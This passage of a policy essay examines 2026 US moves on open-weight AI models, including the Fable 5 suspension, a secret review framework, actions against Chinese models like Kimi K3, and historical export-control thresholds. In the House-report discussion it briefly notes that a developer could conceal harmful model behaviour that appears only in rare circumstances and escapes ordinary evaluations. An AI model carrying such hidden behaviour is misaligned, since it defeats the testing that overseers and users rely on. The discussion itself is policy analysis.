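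This at least tells developers roughly where the line would be, but its effect depends on whether the comparison stays fixed. If officials keep comparing new models with GPT-5.6, more open models will reach that level every year as training methods improve. The April 2024 text of SB 1047 also used a fixed comparison, to a model trained that year. If officials instead update the comparison with each new generation, open models that remain some months behind the best closed ones would stay out of scope. The official's description fits either approach.

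The officials who spoke to WIRED worried about both excluding open models from review and including them. If only closed models could earn official approval, companies might avoid open ones even when they were cheaper, and American developers would then have less reason to make them. But a review lasting up to 30 days could also slow those developers down. Some open-source companies had already raised the worry about exclusion. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) wrote that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model at all, and that some feared customers would prefer "government-approved" closed ones. A decision to include open models would therefore not necessarily be hostile, since some of the developers it covered might welcome a way to get their models approved.

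Even a voluntary review matters more for an open developer than for a closed one. Nobody can recall published weights, so officials who were unsure about an open model would have more reason to ask its developer not to release it.

The predicted change had not publicly happened by early December, nearly four months after WIRED's report. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework. At the end of that month, the administration turned to a voluntary accord with six large companies, which the president described as self-policing. When officials met the signatories on 3 December, the White House announced dates for auditors and board committees to begin work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) does not mention open models.

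That silence doesn't show that officials dropped the idea, because they could have revised an unpublished framework and told only the companies concerned. Outsiders couldn't look for clues in the government's published tests either. The Commerce Department's small AI testing centre had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). An open-source developer who wanted to know in December whether the August exemption still applied would have had to ask an official and trust the answer.

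### Whether the events support the distrust

These events give considerable support to people who doubt promises about thresholds. The Commerce Department shut down a widely used product within hours under a general law. This is the fifth failure described earlier, in which the government acts under a power that has no threshold. Even a perfectly drafted compute threshold in another statute would have made no difference. The first assurance that the federal government gave open developers under its new review was also provisional from the day companies heard it.

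There is also substantial counter-evidence. Both suspended models were closed, and the framework exempted open ones. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of competition from Chinese models. Officials could have used that summer's hacking incidents as a pretext for restricting open models, but they chose the exemption instead. However, they were separately considering other measures against Chinese open models, so their support was not unconditional.

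The June order would also have had less effect if Fable 5 had been an open model. Anthropic could switch it off for everyone because every user depended on the company's servers. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, people would have kept running their own copies in June. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch", and customers who shared their concern would have had a new reason to prefer models they could run themselves.

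That advantage applies only to models that are already out. No developer can publish weights for Americans alone, so a similar order issued before a model's publication would effectively ban its release. Nobody has tested whether the Commerce Department could lawfully issue such an order, and these events don't indicate how a court would rule.

Federal policy on AI models moved both toward and away from tighter control in 2026. The government imposed a restriction in June and withdrew it 18 days later. It exempted open models in August, considered including them, and then spent the autumn promoting self-regulation. Frequent changes are a problem for developers even when some are favourable, because a company that needs a year to plan, train and release an open model could not have relied on any federal position from 2026 lasting that long.

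Officials also did not break any known promise to open-source developers. When they presented the framework, they said they were considering whether to add open models, and a White House official later told WIRED roughly how capable a model would have to be to fall under it. The episode is therefore better evidence that the administration was undecided than that it made a promise in bad faith.

### How far safety advocates were responsible

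Among public advocates of AI safety, Anthropic had the clearest influence on these events. In April it warned that its Mythos model was adept at finding software vulnerabilities, and strictly limited the model's release. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the administration's safety initiative accelerated after that warning. But the initiative may have begun earlier. In Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), one of two sources who described a federal testing framework said officials had been working on it before Mythos.

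Anthropic did not control the result of whatever it started. It disputed the order that suspended its models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, but the framework made reviews voluntary and exempted open models. The Straits Times described the exemption as a setback for him.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable federal rules, said the framework could not work if only technology companies knew what was in it. Semafor reported that AI safety advocates also criticised the secrecy. Opponents of regulation such as Thierer shared this criticism.

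People with an interest in open models also had access to the decision-makers. Mitchell reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, met Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump in the week before the framework meeting. The timing is a reason to doubt that safety groups had the final say, though it doesn't prove that Huang won the exemption.

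AI safety advocates bear some indirect responsibility for the suspension. For years they had urged governments to treat the most capable models as a security concern and examine them before release, which probably made officials readier to do so. The size of that effect is hard to judge, because a model that could find exploitable flaws in widely used software would have worried even a national security official who had never heard of the AI safety movement. The law behind the suspension also predates the dispute over open weights, and Congress did not pass it at the movement's request.

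Who was to blame may not matter much to an open-source developer. The officials who suspended Fable 5 and decided the framework's scope had never offered anyone conditional openness. Even a sincere promise in May from Anthropic or a safety institute to leave weaker open models alone would not have bound the Commerce Department in June or the White House in August.

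## From misuse to competition with China as the reason for restriction

The Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, reportedly because officials feared that people would use it for hacking, a reason for restriction that conditional openness allows. A month later, officials were considering action against Chinese open-weight models. They objected in part that American companies were adopting these cheap models and that the makers had copied American technology, and passing a safety test would not resolve either objection.

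### Why passing a safety test may not be enough

A promise to leave harmless models alone is enough only if harm is the only reason for restricting a model. Suppose independent testers find that the small company's model, trained with 5×10^25 FLOP, gives no real help with a biological attack or a cyberattack. That result is decisive if the government restricts models because of misuse, but irrelevant if it restricts them because a rival country gains from them. In the second case, there is no danger threshold to defend. A good result might even count against the model, since a rival gains more from a cheap, safe model that millions of people use than from a dangerous one that companies are afraid to use.

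Which models a government restricts also depends on how it thinks China gains. If Americans build on Chinese models, China gains customers, influence and perhaps leverage over companies that depend on it. A government that fears this will restrict Chinese models and may well promote American ones. But China also gains when an American developer publishes weights, because Chinese laboratories and the Chinese military can download them. A government that worries about that has a reason to restrict American open models, even harmless ones.

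### DeepSeek and the Hawley bill

In 2023 and 2024, most arguments for restricting open weights were about harm. Neither the safety organisations' proposals nor California's SB 1047 treated models differently based on their developers' nationality.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a low-cost model and American technology stocks plunged. The bill would have banned the import of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after it became law. The ban covered anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, with no compute threshold, capability test or exception for harmless models. Anyone who wilfully broke it would have faced the criminal penalties for export control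 violations.

Hawley's bill included criminal penalties, unlike the passages 1a3orn had quoted a year earlier, and it would probably have covered anyone who downloaded DeepSeek's weights after the ban took effect. But the bill came from a senator worried about China, not from a safety organisation.

The same section banned exports of AI technology to China. Putting weights on a public website makes them available there, so on a broad reading the bill would have stopped American open releases too. The ban's scope would have depended partly on regulations that the Commerce Department had to write.

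Senator Hawley's office, in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, called DeepSeek "data-harvesting" but also appealed to "American economic superiority". The privacy complaint is weak against open-weight models, because a company can run a downloaded model on its own servers without sending data to China. Airbnb, for example, says it uses its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keep the data separate.

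Within two weeks, Gupta and Reddie (2025) used the economic argument against the bill in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, warning that it could damage the technical dominance Hawley wanted to protect. Hawley was the bill's only sponsor. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee on the day he introduced it, and in July 2026 LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) still listed it there, without amendments.

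### Kimi K3 and the distillation dispute

American accusations that Chinese developers had distilled closed American models, by training on their outputs, drew attention in February 2026. The accusations gave officials a complaint about Chinese models that did not depend on the models' capabilities. In April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told PBS that picking out unauthorised distillation from the mass of legitimate requests would be like looking for needles in an enormous haystack.

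In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* in Global Times, a Chinese state-linked newspaper. Axios described K3 as approaching the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable model. According to Stan (2026), in *White House*, a White House official also claimed that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed.

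Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's systems. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Moonshot. Even if Anthropic identified the accounts correctly, the count doesn't show how much of K3's ability came from Claude's answers and how much from Moonshot's own work.

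On 23 July the British and American government testing centres published a joint evaluation of K3's hacking ability, which they found to be significantly below that of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). That same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" for Chinese firms whose covert, large-scale distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. The evaluation covered only cyber capabilities, so it could not show that K3 was harmless. But its reassuring result on a major misuse risk had no bearing on Bessent's threat, because the allegation against Moonshot was about how it had made K3.

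Officials tried to keep this complaint separate from openness. Kratsios said that legitimate distillation, used to make smaller and more efficient models, played a vital role in open innovation, and he objected only to "large-scale, covert" distillation aimed at stealing technology. That would spare most small developers who distil models, but he gave no figure for "large-scale". According to Axios' summary, the administration also treats violations of American companies' terms as a sign of theft. If breaking those terms is enough, the company that owns the larger model can help decide which open models are legitimate by changing its terms. The small company in the earlier example might then have the legitimacy of its distilled model questioned, although nobody has alleged that the model is dangerous or Chinese.

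### What officials considered and what they did

The K3 dispute revived plans that officials had already rejected. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), relying on unnamed sources, describes four from 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts the American goods and technology that listed organisations can obtain.
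- The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered issuing an advisory on threats from Chinese laboratories, which would have discouraged American companies from using their models.
- The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

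Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all four. By the time Moonshot released K3, some of those officials had left the government, and advocates of a tougher policy on China had become more vocal. Axios also mentions new fears about cybersecurity, so competition was not the only motive.

Diplomacy could also protect Chinese developers. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a panel of federal agencies had approved putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies on the Entity List, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A rule based on misuse would treat a dangerous DeepSeek model the same way during trade talks, because the talks wouldn't make it less dangerous. If the aim is to gain an advantage over China, officials can restrict or spare the same model depending on what they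 want from Beijing at the time.

The government may not need a formal ban to restrict Chinese models. One of Axios' sources called the actual approach "slower and more durable", pointing to procurement rules, threats of Entity List action and public pressure on American companies. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* compares this with a prediction by Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, that the government could "create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". A developer could not challenge such pressure by showing its model was below a threshold, because the government would never have formally declared the model too dangerous.

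In November, the administration was considering making companies say on their websites which Chinese models they used. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support, and officials had "stopped short of restricting or taking punitive action" against Chinese AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

The chairmen of two House committees called for further restrictions on 20 November, when they published the results of a seven-month investigation. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, their 12 recommendations included banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These were only recommendations, but a Department of Homeland Security order had already excluded DeepSeek's technology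 from federal civilian systems.

The chairmen gave both kinds of reason. The report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China compares Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which small American carriers bought because it was affordable and worked. One of its five findings is that China distributes open weights to make other countries dependent. Another is that the risks grow as the models improve, and that a model's behaviour and security properties may differ in ways ordinary evaluations don't detect.

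Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds that last argument vague, since it could apply to any AI system, and thinks the larger risk is that American laboratories cannot compete. He cites figures from the report showing that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. The security argument has some force, because a developer could conceal harmful behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But it should worry anyone relying on conditional openness, since a developer cannot use ordinary tests to rebut the claim that they are inadequate.

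### What export controls can and cannot reach

People who have downloaded K3 do not depend on the developer's servers, as Fable 5's users do. Uko (2026) notes in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make an outright American ban nearly impossible to enforce. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints.

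The government could most easily enforce a ban on existing Chinese models against companies such as Airbnb, which have lawyers and auditors and could lose customers. Those companies also matter most if the aim is to keep China from winning American business. A hacker with a copy of the weights on a private machine would be much harder to stop. The ban would therefore do more to limit Chinese competition than to prevent misuse, whatever reason officials gave for it.

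Controls have more effect on future models. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has used licence requirements to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing from advanced American chips in foreign data centres. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, shipments of the most powerful chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence but are not completely banned, and American companies operating there are exempt.

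Moonshot rents much of its training computation abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites unnamed people close to the companies, who predict that if Moonshot lost that access entirely, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more. One thought Kimi K4 might not appear until around the middle of 2027. The article also reports that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its target for a new flagship, partly because American laboratories had become better at blocking distillation, though it released a smaller model that month.

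The chip rule would delay a harmless K4 as much as a dangerous one. It does not restrict anyone's use of published weights, but it could still leave American developers with fewer open models to build on. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A developer that relied on future versions of Kimi would have to wait longer or find another supplier.

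### The China argument for more open models

Open-weight models received 60% of the tokens in American requests in August 2026, according to figures Uren cites from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. Most of those models were Chinese. Someone who fears dependence on China can conclude that Americans need a better open model of their own. The July industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argued that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem, and the House report's first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative".

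Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August. It would direct the Commerce Department to support adoption of American open models, identify what prevents people from using them, and help connect developers with the government. On 1 September, Evans' office announced that a subcommittee had approved the bill and sent it to the full committee (*Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026) lists it at the committee stage, with no vote by the full House.

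The bill would help American open developers, but as Evans' office describes it, it does not promise that they may publish their models. It would require Commerce to promote open models but would not bar it from restricting them, and another law could still impose a danger threshold. The bill's required assessments of misuse and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats concern models from foreign adversaries, so they would not cover an American model with the same abilities.

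The bill defines a qualified open model by who developed it and who makes it available. This definition is easy to apply to a model that an American company trains from scratch, but less clear if an American start-up fine-tunes K3 and publishes the result. An official might treat the start-up as the developer, or decide that a model still mostly made in Beijing should not qualify. Models with this kind of mixed origin are common in open development, so the status of many models might depend on how officials interpret "developed".

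### Amodei's order of reasons

In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei says his primary concern is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or carry out extreme repression. He names the Chinese Communist Party as the most capable threat. His secondary concern is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend.

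Amodei argues that putting China first does not support restrictions on Chinese open models. He writes that whether an authoritarian government publishes its weights is irrelevant to his first concern, and that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its military and security services. He thinks open weights may add risk only under the second concern, because developers lose control of them. He opposes banning American companies from using Chinese models because legitimate businesses are unlikely to plan attacks.

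So for Amodei, misuse is still the reason to worry about open weights in particular. His remedies for the first concern, export controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation, apply to Chinese developers whether or not they publish weights. He acknowledges that many of the companies he accuses of distillation do publish them. His target is the Chinese state, but that may matter little to an American who builds on Kimi. If the controls work as he hopes, future versions of Kimi will be weaker or arrive later.

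An official who shares Amodei's first concern could sincerely adopt his ranking and use it to justify restricting American open weights, though Amodei himself does not draw that conclusion. If the aim is to keep powerful AI from the Chinese military, an American company that publishes a powerful model has given that military a copy. Amodei's argument that openness is irrelevant applies to models that China already has, but not to American models that it would otherwise lack.

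Amodei says he has held both positions "consistently for many years" and set them out in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. If the essay does contain them, he held them about six months before Moonshot released K3 and critics accused Anthropic of wanting to suppress competitors. That counts against the suspicion that he invented the China argument in response. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, describes the essay as the first place he set out the two scenarios, so the claim that he has held these positions for many years depends on his word.

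Anthropic's conduct over SB 1047 in 2024 also does not settle whether Amodei's reasons for restriction changed. The company negotiated over a bill about catastrophic harm, but a California bill was a poor place to propose controls on chip exports, so a focus on misuse there does not show that Amodei cared less about China. Writings from 2023 or 2024 in which he weighed the two concerns against each other would be better evidence. Even if his reasons have not changed, he does not decide which reasons Congress or the Commerce Department will act on.

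### Whether the reason changed or different people raised another

Competition with China became a second reason for restriction, alongside misuse. The White House official who spoke to WIRED in August expected testing for any open model that matched the frontier models' capabilities, wherever it came from. Even the politicians most concerned about China still made some arguments about misuse, as the assessments in Evans' bill show.

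The argument about competition with China came mostly from people outside the safety organisations that had proposed thresholds in 2023. None of them, including Hawley, Bessent and the two House chairmen, is known to have promised to leave harmless models alone. Their actions are therefore not evidence that safety advocates made the offer in bad faith, but the offer gives limited protection, because others can restrict a harmless model without breaking any promise of their own.

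The closed laboratories are harder to judge because they have argued about both safety and China, and they would profit from restrictions on cheap competitors. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic used national security to argue for restrictions on Chinese rivals. One of Axios' sources said that leading laboratories or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. If that is accurate, some of them kept seeking a ban while looking for an argument that would succeed. But the source is anonymous and disliked the measures, and Axios does not name the laboratories or give their reasons. Amodei denies that Anthropic ever advocated a ban on open weights, which conflicts with the source's account if Anthropic was one of those laboratories. His denial is compatible with the New York Times account,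 since he openly supports measures against Chinese developers.

Developers now face restriction on two separate grounds, misuse and competition with China, and passing a test for one does not help with the other. An American company that publishes a harmless model it trained itself currently benefits from concern about China, because officials want an alternative to Chinese models such as Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. That could change if officials came to worry less about Americans using Chinese models and more about China using American ones.

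## Which way technology thresholds have moved in the past

Technology thresholds have loosened as well as tightened, though people who distrust them often assume they only get stricter. Three American export controls partly test that assumption. The US government repeatedly raised its limit on powerful computers, dropped most of its limits on encryption, and tightened its limits on AI chips. AI developers have also loosened some of their own limits, which safety advocates resent. Officials could still lower a threshold because they fear misuse or because they fear China.

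### Computers

In the 1990s American companies needed a licence to export a computer above a certain speed, because a foreign military could use one to design weapons or break codes. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003), a report for Congress, traces how the limit changed. The table's figures from 1996 onward are for a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

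| Date | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000, or 2,000 for military users |
| July 1999 | 12,300, or 6,500 for military users |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years as ordinary computers became faster. A new desktop computer in 2001 ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, at least ten times the speed that had required a licence in 1992.

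Much of the pressure to raise the limit came from computer makers. They argued that foreign competitors would make any sale the limit blocked, and that buyers could link ordinary machines into a cluster as powerful as a restricted one. The 2002 increase began with a letter from the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group. Industry representatives told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which ran at about 190,000 MTOPS, would reach the market in large numbers early that year.

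Congress's auditors checked this claim. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that only one of the ten companies the president had named as makers of such servers, Unisys, was producing one by May. Few buyers in the countries of concern wanted computers that fast. In 2001 exporters applied for only 16 licences at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and the government approved all but one.

The law required the president to assess what a foreign military could do with the computers that were no longer restricted, and GAO found that he had not done so adequately. Machines at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the US Defense Department's military computing needs. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the new limit on the market and on what the administration thought it could control. The State Department accepted some of the criticism but replied that clusters had made the old limit unenforceable.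 But a Defense Department analysis found that a cluster could not match a single powerful machine.

GAO had made a similar complaint in *Export Controls* (1998), which found that the 1996 increase relied on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its claim that such computers had become uncontrollable.

In 1997 Congress, worried about weapons proliferation, tried to slow the increases. It required exporters to give notice of sales above 2,000 MTOPS to the countries of concern, and let several departments object. The president could raise the notice level only six months after justifying the change to Congress. The licence limit still rose five more times by January 2002. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls, but he left them in place because the law required them.

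### Encryption

The US government once controlled most encryption exports under the same law as weapons. Later limits depended partly on key length, the number of binary digits, or bits, in the secret key that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try, so a 128-bit key has 2^72, or nearly 5×10^21, times as many possible keys as a 56-bit key.

The limits fell away in about four years:

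- In December 1996 the government moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. It eased exports to financial institutions and exports of products with key recovery, which lets a third party, such as the police, obtain the key.
- In December 1998 it let companies export 56-bit products to users almost anywhere. Banks, medical organisations and online merchants in certain countries could have 128 bits or more, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). The government also retreated from its key recovery requirements.
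- In January 2000 it allowed exports of any strength to individuals, companies and other non-government users, as the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control Regulations* (2000) set out. Countries the government linked to terrorism remained an exception.

Software companies wanted to sell encryption abroad, and an industry-sponsored study had counted 805 competing products from 35 countries. Privacy groups and supporters of the internet, who had no products to sell, also wanted looser rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* says that the Commerce Department widened its January 2000 rule after criticism from all three groups. That October the department relaxed the rules again because the European Union had eased exports among 23 countries. The notice in the Federal Register (2000) says that the administration did not want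 American companies to be at a disadvantage.

Encryption is the closest of the three cases to open weights, since anyone can copy software at almost no cost. Under the relaxed rules, a developer could publish open-source encryption code after notifying the government, without waiting for a review. But once criminals have a code that nobody can break, a longer key hardly helps them, while a more capable AI model may let them do things they could not do before. A government that lifted its encryption limits could therefore roughly foresee the risk, but officials deciding whether to lift limits on the next generation of AI models can't be as sure of the risk they would be taking.

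### AI chips

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the chips best suited to training AI. The rule covered chips that exceeded both a performance limit and a limit on how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 to comply.

The department redrew the line a year later. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a data-centre chip fell into the most restricted group if

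P ≥ 4800, or P ≥ 1600 and P / A ≥ 5.92

where P is the chip's total processing performance, which combines its speed with the length of the numbers it handles, and A is roughly its area in square millimetres. The ratio P / A is its performance density.

Suppose a company replaces one chip rated at 4,800 with two rated at 2,400. Each is well under the first limit, but if each has an area of 400 square millimetres, its density is 6 and the restriction applies. Spreading the same performance over 800 square millimetres would lower the density to 3, but a second group, with lower limits, covered that design too. The company could still sell it to China if it notified the department first and officials did not object.

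The Bureau of Industry and Security itself drove this change because it had learned that some unrestricted chips were nearly as good for training AI as the restricted ones, and it wanted to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get round the limit. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected the density test to catch the A800 and H800. The bureau also cited reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries, and it extended the licence requirement to more countries.

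Many of the 43 public comments on the 2022 rule asked for narrower or simpler controls. A member of Congress forwarded a constituent's warning that foreign products would replace American ones, much as computer makers had argued two decades earlier. The bureau simplified some provisions and exempted many chips not meant for data centres, but it did not accept the warning about foreign products as a reason to leave the A800 and H800 uncontrolled.

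The department did not change the performance limit of 4,800. It restricted more chips by dropping the condition about data exchange and adding the one about density, so it could have done this without breaking a promise never to lower the limit. Nvidia had followed the published rule, but officials regarded the kind of chip it made as a workaround. Officials might respond the same way to a developer who deliberately trains an open model just under a compute threshold, or distils a larger one to stay below it.

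Later changes to the chip controls went both ways. In April 2025, for example, the government stopped sales of another Nvidia chip, the H20, to China, then agreed within a few months to allow them again.

### Developers' own safety policies

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises it, the company undertook to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced that pledge with narrower ones. In the July edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company promises to delay a highly capable model if necessary in two situations:

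- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

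Neither promise applies if a rival with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the company to decide at the time.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive was blunter about competition, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

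In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the adjustment and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Meta's framework of February 2025 went further, and it mattered more for open weights because Meta was publishing them. Meta set its danger thresholds by whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a model that gave only the help people could already get elsewhere would not reach them.

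These clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Measuring this makes sense because keeping a model private does little good when anyone can download an equally capable one. But every open release permanently raises the baseline. If a policy allowed any release that raised some measure of risk by up to 10%, ten releases in a row could multiply that risk by 2.6.

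### The complaint from safety advocates

Many safety advocates make the opposite complaint to open-source advocates, that developers raise the danger threshold whenever their models get close to it. After Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February, thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some of them had concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

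Anthropic's own list of changes to its safety policy gives some support to the view that thresholds loosen over time. In October 2024 it downgraded a threshold for models able to replicate and adapt autonomously. Reaching that threshold had automatically required stricter safeguards, but after the change it only prompted more testing and faster preparation. The company also lengthened one deadline for comprehensive testing from three months to six. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring its next security standard to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders, and it first applied that standard the same month. In July 2026 it revised its threshold for automated AI research so that a model that greatly sped up research would not cross it if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace steady.

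Anthropic explained these changes by saying it had come to think that the original level of autonomy did not require the stricter safeguards, and that a few insiders capable of stealing a model would not much affect the risks the security standard was meant to address. Both explanations may be right, but the company wrote the rules, judged its own models by them and benefited when they became easier to meet. An open-source developer would be unlikely to accept an equally plausible explanation from a regulator that had just lowered a threshold.

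Anthropic has also sometimes made its policy stricter. It added a threshold for models that accelerate AI research in 2024 and one for models that help state weapons programmes in 2025. When its biological tests gave unclear results, it applied the stronger safeguards. In late November 2026, nine months after dropping the pledge to pause, it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's chief executive called the training delay a proactive step, not a response to a particular danger. A company can evidently be more cautious than its written policy requires, but outsiders cannot rely on that extra caution.

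Both complaints can be true because they concern different developers' models. Anthropic loosened limits on models it sells, which gives open-source developers little evidence of how a government advised by Anthropic would treat competing models.

### Which conditions apply to open weights

Thresholds sometimes loosen, but we can't tell how often from a handful of prominent changes in different industries. Someone who picked other cases might find a different mix of tightening and loosening. The three government controls also restricted sales abroad, whereas a threshold for open weights would restrict what Americans may publish at home. These cases don't help predict what officials will do when they act without a threshold, as they did when they suspended Fable 5.

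With that caution, the table compares the circumstances of the three controls with those of open weights in late 2026.

| Circumstance | Computers and encryption (loosened) | AI chips in 2023 (tightened) | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary products reach the limit | Yes for computers | Less clearly | Likely under a fixed compute threshold |
| Foreign substitutes | Many for encryption, disputed for computers | Commenters expected them | Many, mostly Chinese |
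| Organised companies oppose the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officials are worried about a particular rival | Yes for computers | Yes | Yes |
| Officials think they can enforce the limit | Increasingly not | Yes, after closing gaps | Before release, but hardly after |

The clearest difference between these cases is whether officials thought they could enforce the limit. They came to believe that buyers could get powerful computers or strong encryption whatever the United States did, but in 2023 they still thought they could keep the best chips from China by fixing the rule. Commercial pressure was present every time, so it cannot by itself explain why the outcomes differed. Worry about China did not decide the outcome either, since officials allowed exports of faster computers there while Congress was complaining about Chinese military use.

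Published open weights resemble encryption in this respect. Before publication, the government has a much better chance of controlling a model, because training a leading one still takes many of those same chips, and relatively few companies can afford them. Experience with encryption is therefore more reassuring for users of existing open models than for developers of future ones.

Foreign competition may also affect the rules for open models differently than it did for computers. American computer makers could argue that if they did not sell to China, a Japanese company would. The main foreign suppliers of open models are Chinese, so the same argument could lead to looser rules for American companies and tighter ones for Chinese companies such as Moonshot.

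Officials also have less room to learn from a mistake with open models than they had with computers. After a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers, Russia agreed, following two years of negotiation, to move them to a commercial centre. No negotiation could recover every copy of an open model, so officials have reason to raise a threshold more slowly than they did for computers. If they raised it anyway because many companies had begun to train above it, open-source developers would get the looser rule they wanted. Safety advocates could object, as the auditors did in 2002, that officials had looked at what was on the market without checking what it could do.

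## Why safety advocates cannot bind future regulators

We can't tell from the past record which way officials will move a threshold for open models. A safety advocate can't settle the question by promising that models below 10^26 FLOP will stay legal, because future legislators and regulators would have to keep that promise, and she has no power over them. Even a regulator who sincerely made the promise might later have good reasons to break it.

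### Why a sincere promise can fail

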